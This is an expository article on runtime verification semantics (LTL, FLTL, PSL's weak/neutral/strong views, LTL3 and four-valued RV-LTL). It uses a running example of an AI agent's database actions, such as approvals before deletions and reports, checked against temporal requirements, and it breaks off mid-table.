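# Four-valued and presumptive verdicts in runtime verification

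## Runs, temporal requirements and verdicts

Runtime verification checks a computer system against a requirement while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's behaviour one step at a time and outputs a verdict after each one. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents the method as a complement to model checking, which explores all the behaviours of a model of the system in advance. A monitor does not need such a model. It follows the one run that actually happens, so it also works on systems whose internals nobody can inspect.

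A monitor has only the part of the run that has already happened, but many requirements also concern the rest. For example, a server that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next one. Some monitors output true or false only when nothing that happens later could change the verdict, and "inconclusive" until then. Others also output "presumably true" and "presumably false", which they may revise at the next step. A monitor's verdict domain is the set of verdicts it can output, together with rules for combining them.

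### Traces, prefixes and monitors

To describe a run, an engineer picks some atomic propositions, which are named facts that are true or false at any given moment. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, gives light_on and door_open as examples. A state is the set of propositions that are true at one step; all other propositions are false. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of states, and a prefix is the finite part of a run that the monitor has read so far. Theorists usually take the whole trace to be infinite because they have in mind systems meant to keep interacting with their surroundings, such as operating systems and industrial controllers. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) calls these reactive systems.

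In this example, an AI agent is working on a database. Six propositions describe each step: open (the agent opens a database connection), close (the agent closes a database connection), ok (a human gives approval), del (the agent deletes data), report (the agent files a report) and pass (the software tests pass). The run so far has six steps.

| Step | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {open} | The agent opens a connection; the tests fail |
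| 1 | {ok, pass} | A human gives approval; the tests pass |
| 2 | {del} | The agent deletes data; the tests fail |
| 3 | {close, pass} | The agent closes the connection; the tests pass |
| 4 | {open} | The agent opens a connection again; the tests fail |
| 5 | {report, pass} | The agent files a report; the tests pass |

The tests pass at the odd steps and fail at the even ones, and the agent has not closed the connection it opened at step 4.

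Formally, a monitor is usually a Moore machine, which has finitely many internal states, a starting state, a rule that determines the next internal state from the current one and the input, and an output for each internal state. It does not store the trace, so its memory stays the same size however long the run gets. A monitor for "the agent eventually files a report" needs two internal states, one for "no report yet" and one for "report seen". Verdict domains differ on what the monitor should output in the "no report yet" state.

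### Linear temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace. Write the trace as w = a₀a₁a₂… and let wᵢ be the part of it that starts at step i. An atomic proposition p holds of w if p belongs to the first state, a₀, and "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) have their ordinary meaning. The temporal operators look further along the trace:

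- X φ, "next φ": φ holds of w₁.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds of wₖ for some k ≥ 0. The present step counts.
- G φ, "always φ": φ holds of wₖ for every k ≥ 0.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": for some k ≥ 0, ψ holds of wₖ, and φ holds of wₗ for every l < k. So ψ has to come.
- φ W ψ, "φ weak until ψ": either φ U ψ holds or G φ does. Here ψ may never come, but then φ must hold for ever.

Four requirements on the agent will recur.

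| Name | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | ¬del W ok | No deletion before approval |
| P2 | F report | The agent eventually files a report |
| P3 | G(open → F close) | The agent eventually closes every connection it opens |
| P4 | FG pass | From some point on the tests always pass |

The formulas are a little more exact than the plain readings, and in places more lenient. P1 requires an approval at or before the first deletion. One approval is therefore enough for all later deletions, and an agent that never deletes anything satisfies P1 without approval. With U in place of W, approval would be required even if the agent never deleted anything. P3 allows a close at the same step as the open, and a single close is enough for any number of earlier opens because the formula doesn't distinguish between connections. P4 allows the tests to fail at any finite number of steps, however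 late.

### Good, bad and undecided prefixes

A finite prefix sometimes settles whether a run satisfies a formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use two terms from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi for prefixes that do. A prefix u is good for φ if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w, and bad for φ if uw violates φ for every w. If uw satisfies φ for some w and violates it for others, the prefix is undecided.

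Any extension of a good prefix is good, because the continuations still possible after the longer prefix were all possible after the shorter one. The same goes for bad prefixes. A verdict that rests on a good or bad prefix is therefore definitive, meaning that later steps cannot overturn it.

For P2, every prefix that contains a report is good, and every other prefix is undecided rather than bad, since a report can always come later. For P1, a prefix is bad if it contains a deletion with no approval at or before it, and good if it contains an approval with no deletion before it. Every prefix is undecided for P3, because the agent might close connections at every later step, which satisfies the formula, or open one at every later step and never close any, which violates it. Every prefix is also undecided for P4, because the tests may pass forever or fail forever after it.

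A monitor can find good and bad prefixes by rewriting the formula as it reads each state, a technique called formula progression. It relies on two LTL equivalences, F φ ≡ φ ∨ XF φ and G φ ≡ φ ∧ XG φ, which split a formula into a condition on the present and a condition on the rest of the run. After step 0 of the agent's run, P3 becomes F close ∧ G(open → F close), meaning that a close must still occur and the general rule still applies. The close at step 3 meets the first requirement and returns P3 to its original form. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved with a proof assistant that formula progression detects exactly the good and bad prefixes, provided the tool recognises every leftover formula that is true of all traces or of none. Basic simplifiers miss some of these formulas. For example, X ok ∨ X ¬ok is true of every trace, but a tool that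 simplifies one step at a time detects this only after reading another state.

Some undecided prefixes can still become good or bad, while others cannot. For p U q, a prefix of three states that contain only p becomes good if the next state contains q, and bad if it contains neither p nor q. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension can make it good or bad. For P3 and P4, even the empty prefix is ugly. A prefix can also become ugly partway through a run. For X ok ∨ GF pass ("approval comes at the second step, or the tests pass infinitely often"), the two-state prefix is good if the second state contains ok; otherwise, it and all its extensions are ugly.

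Writers disagree about which of these formulas count as "monitorable". Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's definition requires that a formula have no ugly prefixes. A weaker one, usually credited to Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, requires only that it have at least one good or bad prefix. X ok ∨ GF pass meets only the weaker definition, while P3 and P4 meet neither.

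### Classes of requirement

P1, P2, P3 and P4 differ according to a general pattern that Manna and Pnueli set out in 1990. Their construction starts from a set Φ of finite traces, intuitively the prefixes at which things look right. Whether an infinite trace meets the requirement depends on how many of its prefixes belong to Φ.

| Class | Prefixes that must belong to Φ | Example | Φ in the example |
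|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | P1 | No deletion without an approval at or before it |
| Guarantee | At least one | P2 | A report has come |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | P3 | Every open has a close at or after it |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | P4 | The last state contains pass |

If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of the run is enough to show the violation. Likewise, if a run satisfies a guarantee property, some finite prefix is enough to show that it does. For recurrence and persistence properties, a finite prefix may not be enough to show either violation or satisfaction.

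Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties form a fifth class, the obligation properties. An example is G ¬del ∨ F report, which holds if the agent never deletes anything or files a report at some time. Manna and Pnueli explain the name by reading such a formula as a conditional promise, here that if the agent ever deletes something, there is a report somewhere in the run. The formula is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. No finite prefix is enough to show that a run with a deletion and no report violates it, or that a run with neither satisfies it.

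Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa. Every safety or guarantee property is both a recurrence property and a persistence property, and the obligation class is the intersection of recurrence and persistence. Bollig calls guarantee "co-safety", and Manna (2009) calls recurrence "response" in the course slides *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*.

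For monitoring, the border of the obligation class matters most. Amjad and colleagues prove that no obligation property has an ugly prefix, so a definitive verdict always remains possible. Some properties outside the class also have no ugly prefixes. The share of real requirements that are obligations varies by source. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues found 40 obligations among 55 widely used specification patterns, and cite 16 among 25 formulas from the research literature. They also found at least 262, a little over a quarter, among 959 specifications from a competition for program-synthesis tools. Requirements like P3 and P4 are thus common enough that a monitor designer can't ignore them.

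The shape of a formula does not always show its class. The formula a W F b is equivalent to G a ∨ F b, so it is an obligation, although its nested temporal operators make it look like a recurrence property. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz) describes a free web tool that reports the most precise class for any formula a user enters.

### Three ways a trace can end

LTL speaks of infinite traces, and the agent's trace has six states. There are three quite different reasons why it might have no seventh.

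If the agent exited after filing its report at step 5, the six states are the whole run and no close will follow the open at step 4. Amjad and colleagues call such a trace completed, and the finite-trace versions of LTL are logics of completed traces. Manna and Pnueli instead use infinite traces and pad the finished run with either endless copies of its last state or dummy events. The choice of padding affects whether the tests pass at later steps. They always pass if the padding repeats {report, pass}, and always fail if it consists of empty states.

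Or the run may have been cut off because an operator killed the process or the agent used up its allowance of steps. There is no step 6 in this case either, but the agent might have closed the connection there if the run had continued. The missing close is then evidence about when the run was cut off at least as much as about the agent's conduct.

Finally, the observation may have ended while the run continues. This is the usual assumption in runtime verification. Bauer and colleagues explain that there will certainly be a next state, but the monitor does not have it yet. On this assumption, X true ("there is a next step") holds after any prefix, and two states always suffice to settle X pass. Neither holds if the run might stop at any moment. A requirement is fully monitorable if, on every trace, some finite prefix settles whether the trace meets it. Amjad and colleagues cite a result of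 Luca Aceto and others that, once finite runs count as possible behaviours, the only fully monitorable requirements are the one that every trace meets and the one that no trace meets.

The six states are identical in all three situations. To treat the situations differently, a monitor needs information from another source, perhaps an exit signal or a timeout record.

### Verdict domains

Because requirements contain "and", "or" and "not", a verdict domain needs enough structure to combine and compare verdicts accordingly. Bauer and colleagues require it to be a finite de Morgan lattice. Its verdicts are partially ordered by ⊑, from less true to more true, so some pairs may be incomparable. Any two verdicts x and y have a greatest verdict below both, their meet x ⊓ y, which serves as "and", and a least verdict above both, their join x ⊔ y, which serves as "or". Meet and join distribute over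 each other, as "and" and "or" do in ordinary logic. "Not" maps each verdict x to its complement x̄. Complementing twice gives x back, and complementing reverses the order, so if x ⊑ y, then ȳ ⊑ x̄. De Morgan's laws follow from these two properties, so "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)".

The smallest useful lattice has two values, false (⊥) below true (⊤), each the complement of the other. Adding an inconclusive value gives ⊥ ⊏ ? ⊏ ⊤, with ? as its own complement. These three values are totally ordered, so "and" gives the lower of two verdicts and "or" the higher. Thus ? ⊓ ⊥ = ⊥, because a conjunction with one false part is false whatever the other part's value. But ? ⊔ ? = ?, and because ? is its own complement, "x or not x" is no longer always true. The two-valued lattice keeps that law but requires a verdict of true or false even for undecided prefixes.

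A monitor can use the lattice to combine verdicts, but the result is not guaranteed to be the right verdict for the combined formula. Before the agent's run begins, F ok and F ¬ok are both undecided, yet F ok ∨ F ¬ok is true of every trace, since the first state either contains ok or does not. F report and F ¬pass are also undecided, and so is F report ∨ F ¬pass. The inputs to "or" are ? and ? in both cases, but the correct output is ⊤ in the first and ? in the second, so no rule for "or" based only on the two verdicts can get both right. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the three-valued reading of LTL cannot be defined by working up from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues found a way round this by combining the parts' sets of good and bad prefixes instead of their verdicts. Their version of "or" takes the good prefixes of each part and adds those after which every continuation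 satisfies one part or the other. For F ok ∨ F ¬ok, these include the empty prefix.

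## Two and three verdicts, 1995 to 2006

A monitor can always output true or false if it treats the prefix as the whole run. FLTL, the two-valued finite-trace reading of LTL, works this way. It suits finished runs, but its verdicts on runs in progress are often premature. In the 2000s, hardware researchers addressed this by evaluating the same prefix under several conventions about what follows it, while Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart output true or false only once no continuation could change the verdict.

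### The prefix as a finished run

FLTL keeps the formulas of LTL and changes only what happens at the end of the trace. On a trace of n states, with n at least 1, φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at one of the n positions and φ to hold at every position before it. F φ then means that φ holds somewhere between the present step and the last one, and G φ means that it holds at every step in that range. "Next" needs more care, because the last state has no successor. FLTL has two versions of it:

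- X φ, the strong next: there is a next state, and φ holds there.
- X̄ φ, the weak next: if there is a next state, φ holds there.

At the last state, the strong next X φ is false and the weak next X̄ φ is true, whatever φ is. Negating X φ gives X̄ ¬φ. The rules that split a formula into a present part and a later part need both operators, with F φ ≡ φ ∨ XF φ and G φ ≡ φ ∧ X̄G φ. When the trace ends, F φ is therefore false if φ has never held, and G φ is true if φ has held at every state.

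The origin of this reading is disputed. Writers usually cite Manna and Pnueli's 1995 book *Temporal Verification of Reactive Systems: Safety*. Bauer and colleagues also cite it and credit it with the weak next, but they find the strong next in Hans Kamp's 1968 dissertation. Amjad and colleagues object that the 1995 book never mentions finite traces. They point instead to early papers that Pnueli co-wrote, such as *The Glory of the Past* by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985). They call the logic LTLf, the usual name where the runs themselves are finite.

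On the database agent's run, an FLTL monitor outputs the following verdicts.

| After step | P1: no deletion before approval | P2: eventually a report | P3: every open has a later close | P4: from some point on the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |
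| 5 | true | true | false | true |

If the agent exited after step 5, the last row is correct, because the agent filed its report and left a connection open. But the monitor had already output false for P2 five times because the report had not come yet, and step 5 showed that all five verdicts were wrong. The early "true" for P1 was also unreliable, since it would have changed to false if the agent had deleted data at step 1 without approval.

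The verdict for P1 is provisional after step 0 and permanent after step 1, when the approval comes, but the output is the same both times. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart make this their main objection to using only two verdicts. Someone testing a system needs to know whether a requirement is settled or can still be violated.

FLTL also breaks equivalences that engineers rely on when they rewrite formulas. Over infinite traces, X true is the same as true, since there is always a next step. In FLTL, X true is false at the last state of every prefix, even while the system keeps running. ¬X pass and X ¬pass are also equivalent in LTL, but on a one-state trace FLTL makes the first true and the second false.

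### Weak, neutral and strong views

FLTL does not define what formulas mean on the empty trace. Cindy Eisner, Dana Fisman and colleagues defined two readings that cover it, a weak view and a strong view, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), a paper about traces that break off early. They kept the ordinary finite-trace reading as a "neutral" view.

Every formula holds on the empty trace under the weak view, even the formula false, while no formula holds on it under the strong view, even true. The empty trace stands for whatever lies past the last state, so "next" and "until" need no special rules. Negation switches between the views, so ¬φ holds strongly exactly when φ does not hold weakly. Without the switch the strong view would be inconsistent, because it requires that neither φ nor ¬φ hold on the empty trace.

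If the agent has not filed a report, F report holds only weakly, because in the weak view anything holds past the end of the trace. If the agent has also deleted nothing, G ¬del holds weakly and neutrally but not strongly. On any non-empty trace, a formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly, so the three views together sort formulas into four grades.

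The Property Specification Language (PSL), which engineers use to write requirements for chip designs, has a name for each grade. The *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* (2004) from Accellera, an industry standards body, introduces them for simulation, where every observed behaviour is finite. Five of the six people who wrote the 2003 paper are listed as contributors to the manual. The table gives Accellera's descriptions and the matching views.

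| PSL level | Bad state seen? | Future obligations | On a longer trace | Views under which it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds strongly | No | All met | Will hold | All three | F report, after a report |
| Holds | No | All met | May or may not hold | Neutral and weak | G ¬del, before any deletion |
| Pending | No | Not all met | May or may not hold | Weak only | F report, before any report |
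| Fails | Yes | Met or unmet | Will not hold | None | G ¬del, after a deletion |

In their textbook *A Practical Introduction to PSL* (2006), Eisner and Fisman describe "holds strongly" and "holds" as two degrees of holding, and "pending" and "fails" as two degrees of not holding. P3 is "pending" after steps 0 to 2, "holds" after step 3, when the agent closes its connection, and is "pending" again after steps 4 and 5. An industrial language thus had two verdicts for undecided prefixes by 2004. According to Semiconductor Engineering, PSL became the standard IEEE 1850 in September 2005. The IEEE now lists the 2010 edition as "Inactive-Reserved".

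### Where "pending" goes wrong

Accellera's descriptions do not always match the views. For example, F p ∧ G ¬p requires p to happen at some time and also never to happen. On a trace without p, F p holds weakly because p holds of the empty trace past the end, and G ¬p holds weakly because no observed state contains p. The conjunction therefore holds weakly. It does not hold neutrally, because F p does not, so its level is "pending".

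The formula F p ∧ G ¬p can never hold, because G ¬p is false if p occurs and F p is false if it never does. Yet its level stays "pending" as long as p has not occurred, which by Accellera's description means that the formula could still come to hold on a longer trace. Its negation, F p ∨ G ¬p, is true of every infinite trace, but on a trace without p it only "holds" and does not "hold strongly".

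The formula F p ∧ G ¬p would arise only by accident, for example if two people each wrote one half of it, perhaps in separate requirements documents. The verdict "pending" does not show that the halves conflict.

An ordinary requirement can have the same problem if it is worded indirectly. Bauer and colleagues discuss formulas like the following, adapted here to the agent. All three are equivalent over infinite traces, because the formula false never holds.

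| Formula | Level when the agent deletes data | Level one step later |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬del | Fails | Fails |
| G(¬del ∨ X false) | Pending | Fails |
| G(¬del ∨ F false) | Pending | Pending, and so for ever |

A distinction that Kupferman and Vardi drew in 2001 explains the difference. They call a bad prefix informative if it "tells the whole story" of why the formula is false. The bad prefixes of G(¬del ∨ F false) are not informative, because the whole story includes the fact that false never becomes true later, which no finite trace can show. Bauer and colleagues note that the weak view characterises the informative prefixes. Every informative prefix is bad, so "fails" is never premature, and by symmetry neither is "holds strongly", but both verdicts can come late or not at all.

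Bauer and colleagues argue that it may be impractical to require formulas whose bad prefixes are all informative, because Kupferman and Vardi gave a procedure for recognising such formulas but none for rewriting the others, and rewriting by hand may be too hard. They acknowledge that, with their own approach, the user may struggle to see what went wrong when a monitor reports a bad prefix that is not informative.

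### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed LTL3 in a technical report with Oliver Arafat in 2005 and in a conference paper in 2006, and developed it at length in the 2011 article. In LTL3, the verdict on a prefix u, written [u ⊨ φ]₃, depends on all the infinite continuations of u, so there is no convention about the end of the trace. The verdict is ⊤ if u is good for φ, ⊥ if u is bad and ? if u is undecided. Equivalent formulas always get the same verdict because it depends only on infinite traces. All three versions of the no-deletion rule become false at the step where the agent deletes data. Before the system takes its first step, F p ∧ G ¬p is already false and X true is already true.

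The 2011 article illustrates the gain with a C++ program. C++ programs initialise static objects before the main function starts, in an order that the language does not specify. If a thread starts during this phase, it may use a resource that does not exist yet. The requirement is ¬spawn U init, which means that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. During a correct start-up, an FLTL monitor would output false at every step until init occurred. An LTL3 monitor, which needs only three internal states, outputs ? during that time. It changes to ⊥ if a thread starts too early and to ⊤ once initialisation is complete.

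To build a monitor for any formula φ, Bauer and colleagues use Büchi automata. These are finite automata for infinite traces, and one accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The construction has four steps:

1. Translate φ into one Büchi automaton and ¬φ into another.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace.
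3. Read the prefix with both. If the automaton for φ can reach no marked state, no continuation satisfies φ and the verdict is ⊥. If the automaton for ¬φ can reach none, no continuation violates φ and the verdict is ⊤. If each can reach one, the verdict is ?.
4. Make both automata deterministic, combine them into one Moore machine and shrink it to the smallest equivalent one.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but this hardly mattered in practice. The team tried 97 usable LTL formulas from specifications that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had gathered in a survey. For 54 of them, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols, and it was always smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from.

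The other 43 formulas (44 by a later count in the same article) produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "?". P3 and P4 get the same monitor, since every prefix leaves them undecided. Over the agent's whole run, the LTL3 monitor for P1 outputs ? once and then ⊤, the monitor for P2 outputs ? five times and then ⊤, and the monitors for P3 and P4 output only ?. FLTL's verdicts on P3 were premature, but they did distinguish step 3, when every connection was closed, from step 4, when one was open, whereas LTL3 gives ? at both steps.

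Amjad and colleagues write that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property", referring to a formula of the same shape as P3. They are right if a verdict has to be final. Bauer and colleagues called the permanent ? "quite ugly" in 2008, because such requirements are common in practice, and instead looked for a way to divide it.

Even where a definitive verdict always remains possible, an endless series of ? can be hard to interpret. For a safety property such as G ¬del, it would mean that the run satisfies the property, because any violation would have shown up after finitely many steps. For a guarantee property such as P2, it would mean that the run violates the property. For a mixture of the two, it may mean either. If no report ever comes, the monitor for G ¬del ∨ F report outputs ? for ever, whether the run contains a deletion and violates the formula or contains none and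 satisfies it. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, which an endless run of p satisfies and an endless run of q violates, although the monitor outputs ? throughout both.

### Sets of prefixes in place of verdicts

Unlike FLTL and the three views, LTL3 has no way to work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. On the empty trace, ok ∨ ¬ok gets ⊤ although both of its parts get ?, as with F ok ∨ F ¬ok before the agent's run.

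Amjad and colleagues found a way around this that covers every operator of LTL. They give each formula φ two sets of traces, T(φ) for those that suffice to establish φ and F(φ) for those that suffice to refute it. Both sets contain infinite traces as well as finite prefixes. A finite prefix belongs to a set whenever all its infinite continuations do. In the definition below, "completing" a set means adding such prefixes to it.

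- For an atomic proposition such as ok, T contains the non-empty traces whose first state contains ok, and F contains all other non-empty traces.
- For ¬φ, the two sets change places.
- For φ ∧ ψ, T is the intersection of T(φ) and T(ψ), and F is the completed union of F(φ) and F(ψ). For φ ∨ ψ it is the other way round.
- For X φ, T contains the traces that belong to T(φ) once the first state is removed, and F works in the same way.
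- For φ U ψ, T starts with T(ψ). The next set contains the traces in T(φ) that reach T(ψ) after one step, the one after that allows two steps, and so on. T is the completed union of all these sets. F comes from the opposite operations, with intersections for unions and unions for intersections.

A finite prefix gets the verdict ⊤ if it is in T(φ), ⊥ if it is in F(φ), and ? if it is in neither. For ok ∨ ¬ok, the sets T(ok) and T(¬ok) together contain every non-empty trace. The empty trace is in neither set, but all its continuations are in the union, so completion adds it and its verdict is ⊤. For ok ∨ report, some traces begin with neither proposition, so completion does not add the empty trace and its verdict is ?.

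Amjad and colleagues proved that these rules give the same verdicts as the original definition. They also proved that deleting the finite prefixes from T(φ) leaves the infinite traces that satisfy φ in ordinary LTL, and that these traces determine the prefixes. They therefore regard LTL3 as another presentation of LTL rather than a separate logic, and ? as the absence of a truth value rather than a third one. The sets are usually infinite, so a tool still needs automata or formula progression to find the verdict.

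### An earlier tool

A working tool may have produced provisional verdicts before any of these multi-valued readings appeared. In 2000 Doron Drusinsky presented the Temporal Rover, which checks running programs against temporal logic formulas. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later combined LTL3 with FLTL to form the four-valued logic RV-LTL. They wrote that its semantics "seems to correspond" to what the Temporal Rover did, and that as far as they knew nobody had formalized it.

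PSL's levels came closer to RV-LTL than this remark suggests. Bauer and colleagues compared the weak and strong views as separate two-valued logics, without combining them. When combined, the views differ from RV-LTL only on prefixes that are good or bad without being informative, as with F p ∧ G ¬p.

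## RV-LTL adds presumably true and presumably false, 2007 to 2010

An LTL3 monitor for P3 outputs ? at every step, whether or not the agent has left a connection open. An FLTL monitor distinguishes the two situations, but it outputs the same "true" whether that verdict is permanent or could still change. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) combined the two logics into RV-LTL (Runtime Verification Linear Temporal Logic). RV-LTL keeps the LTL3 verdict when it is true or false. When the LTL3 verdict is inconclusive (?), RV-LTL reports the FLTL verdict as "presumably true" (⊤p) or "presumably false" (⊥p).

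Bauer and colleagues first called the verdicts "possibly true" and "possibly false", and the four-valued logic FLTL, in a short workshop abstract with the same title. The full paper introduced the name RV-LTL, and the 2008 technical report changed "possibly" to "presumably", which is the better word because both outcomes are possible after any undecided prefix. The journal article *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010) completed the series.

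### Requests and acknowledgements

The motivating example is G(r → F a), which requires that every request r eventually get an acknowledgement a. P3 has this form, with open as the request and close as the acknowledgement. In their 2008 report, Bauer and colleagues wanted the verdict to indicate that the formula is "probably satisfied" if a prefix ends in a, because the system has answered all requests so far, and "likely to remain unsatisfied" if it ends in r, because a request is still waiting. FLTL already divides the prefixes this way, but it lacks a separate pair of verdicts for cases where no continuation can change the outcome.

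### Four maxims

One example is weak support for a logic, so they also proposed four maxims for any LTL semantics used in monitoring. In the table, u is a non-empty prefix, u₁ is u without its first state, and [u ⊨ φ] is the verdict on φ after u.

| Maxim | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Existential next | X φ is true only if a next state exists and φ is true there, unless φ is true of every trace | If [u ⊨ X φ] = ⊤, then either u has more than one state and [u₁ ⊨ φ] = ⊤, or u has one state and every infinite trace satisfies φ |
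| Complementation by negation | A formula and its negation get complementary verdicts, and these differ | [u ⊨ ¬φ] is the complement of [u ⊨ φ], and [u ⊨ ¬φ] ≠ [u ⊨ φ] |
| Impartiality | The verdict is true or false only if no continuation leads to another answer | If [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤, then uw satisfies φ for every infinite w; if [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥, then uw violates φ for every infinite w |
| Anticipation | The verdict is true or false as soon as all continuations agree | If uw satisfies φ for every infinite w, then [u ⊨ φ] = ⊤; if uw violates φ for every infinite w, then [u ⊨ φ] = ⊥ |

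Impartiality prevents a monitor from deciding too early and anticipation prevents it from deciding too late, so it must give ⊤ to good prefixes, ⊥ to bad prefixes, and neither to undecided prefixes. The other two maxims preserve LTL's treatment of "next" and "not" as far as possible. Existential next needs its exception because anticipation requires X true to be ⊤ even after a single state.

No logic with only two verdicts can be impartial. After the agent's first state, {open}, the formula X pass is undecided, since the tests may pass or fail at the next step. A two-valued monitor must still output ⊤ or ⊥, and some continuation contradicts whichever it outputs. Two verdicts are enough for anticipation, though, because a monitor can output ⊤ after good prefixes and ⊥ after all others.

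The 2008 report compares the older logics with the maxims as follows.

| Maxim | FLTL | Weak view | Strong view | LTL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential next | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Complementation by negation | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Impartiality | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Anticipation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets |

The one-state trace {open} shows every failure. In FLTL, G ¬del is already true on this trace, although the agent may still delete something. X true is false, although a running system always has a next state. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses almost the same pair of formulas to show that finite-trace LTL is neither impartial nor anticipatory.

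In the weak view, X φ holds at the last state for every φ, so even X false holds. In the strong view, X φ holds there for no φ, so even X true does not hold. Both views can give a formula and its negation the same truth value. For example, X pass and ¬X pass both hold in the weak view, and neither holds in the strong view.

LTL3 has the subtler problem of giving ? to both P3 and ¬P3 after {open}. These verdicts are complementary, because ? is its own complement, but they are not different. The maxim on negation in the 2007 paper required only complementary verdicts, so LTL3 met it. LTL3 instead failed that paper's version of existential next, because it had no separate strong and weak versions of "next". The 2008 report loosened existential next and also required the verdicts for a formula and its negation to differ.

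The case for four verdicts depends on that added demand. If a formula is undecided after some prefix, impartiality rules out ⊤ and ⊥, so the formula needs a third verdict. Its negation is also undecided, and the demand requires its verdict to differ from the formula's, so there must be at least four. Without the demand, LTL3 meets all four maxims with three verdicts. Bauer and colleagues justify the demand by arguing that a logic should not merge its evaluations into a single verdict that distinguishes nothing. This is a reasonable goal for a monitor, but it assumes that something useful remains to be distinguished after an undecided prefix.

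### The definition and its lattice

RV-LTL determines its verdict on a non-empty prefix from the verdicts of the two older logics.

| LTL3 verdict | FLTL verdict | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | Either | ⊤ |
| ⊥ | Either | ⊥ |
| ? | ⊤ | ⊤p |
| ? | ⊥ | ⊥p |

The FLTL part distinguishes the strong next X from the weak next X̄, but the LTL3 part does not, because every state of an infinite trace has a successor.

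The four verdicts form a chain, ⊥ ⊏ ⊥p ⊏ ⊤p ⊏ ⊤, so "and" gives the lower of two verdicts and "or" gives the higher. "Not" exchanges ⊤ with ⊥ and ⊤p with ⊥p. The result is a de Morgan lattice but not a Boolean one, because joining ⊤p with its complement ⊥p gives ⊤p rather than ⊤.

The chain ranks verdicts by truth, not by how much the monitor knows, so the two definitive verdicts are at opposite ends. A monitor can switch back and forth between ⊥p and ⊤p, so a run need not move along the chain in one direction. *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (2024) orders the verdicts differently and adds a fifth to serve as the least upper bound of ⊤p and ⊥p, which otherwise have none.

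Replacing both presumptive verdicts in RV-LTL with ? gives LTL3. Merging ⊤p with ⊤ and ⊥p with ⊥ gives FLTL, except on prefixes where LTL3 already gives ⊤ or ⊥ and FLTL gives the opposite. For example, after one state, X true is ⊤ in RV-LTL but ⊥ in FLTL.

The proof that RV-LTL meets the maxims is short:

- **Impartiality and anticipation.** RV-LTL gives ⊤ or ⊥ exactly when LTL3 does, and LTL3 meets both maxims.
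- **Existential next.** Suppose that X φ gets ⊤ after u. Then every infinite continuation of u satisfies X φ. If u has more than one state, every continuation of u₁ satisfies φ, so φ gets ⊤ after u₁. If u has only one state, nothing remains once that state is gone, so φ must be true of every infinite trace.
- **Complementation by negation.** If u is good for φ, it is bad for ¬φ, so the verdicts are ⊤ and ⊥. If u is bad for φ, they are ⊥ and ⊤. If u is undecided for φ, it is undecided for ¬φ as well. FLTL then gives the two formulas opposite values, so one gets ⊤p and the other ⊥p. No verdict is its own complement, so the two always differ.

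The proof relies on very few properties of FLTL. If ⊤p and ⊥p were swapped in the definition, so that a waiting request made P3 "presumably true", the logic would still meet all four maxims. The maxims constrain ⊤ and ⊥ tightly, but for the presumptive verdicts they require only that a formula and its negation get opposite ones. The case for using FLTL to choose between the presumptive verdicts therefore rests on the request/acknowledge example and any other formulas it suits. Amjad and colleagues call RV-LTL an "ad-hoc layering" of one logic on another for the related reason that FLTL is a logic of completed traces, while the monitor applies it to a trace that is still growing.

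Some writers call the same logic LTL4. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) defines ⊤p directly, as the verdict when the formula holds under FLTL and at least one infinite continuation violates it. Taken literally, this condition overlaps with the one for ⊥. For example, after one state, `¬X true` holds under FLTL because the trace has no next state, but every infinite continuation violates the formula, so both ⊤p and ⊥ apply. The conflict disappears if the monitor checks for ⊤ and ⊥ first, as the original definition requires.

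### Deriving the verdicts for G(r → F a)

The unwinding rules F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ and G φ ≡ φ ∧ X̄ G φ hold in RV-LTL, because they hold in both LTL and FLTL. Applying the rule for G to the whole formula and the rule for F to its inner part gives

G(r → F a) ≡ (¬r ∨ a ∨ X F a) ∧ X̄ G(r → F a).

At the last observed state, X F a is false in FLTL because there is no later state to contain a. X̄ G(r → F a) is true because there is no later state to break the rule. This leaves only ¬r ∨ a to check. At an earlier state that contains r but not a, X F a must be true, so a later observed state must contain a.

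| Prefix | What decides the FLTL value | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|---|
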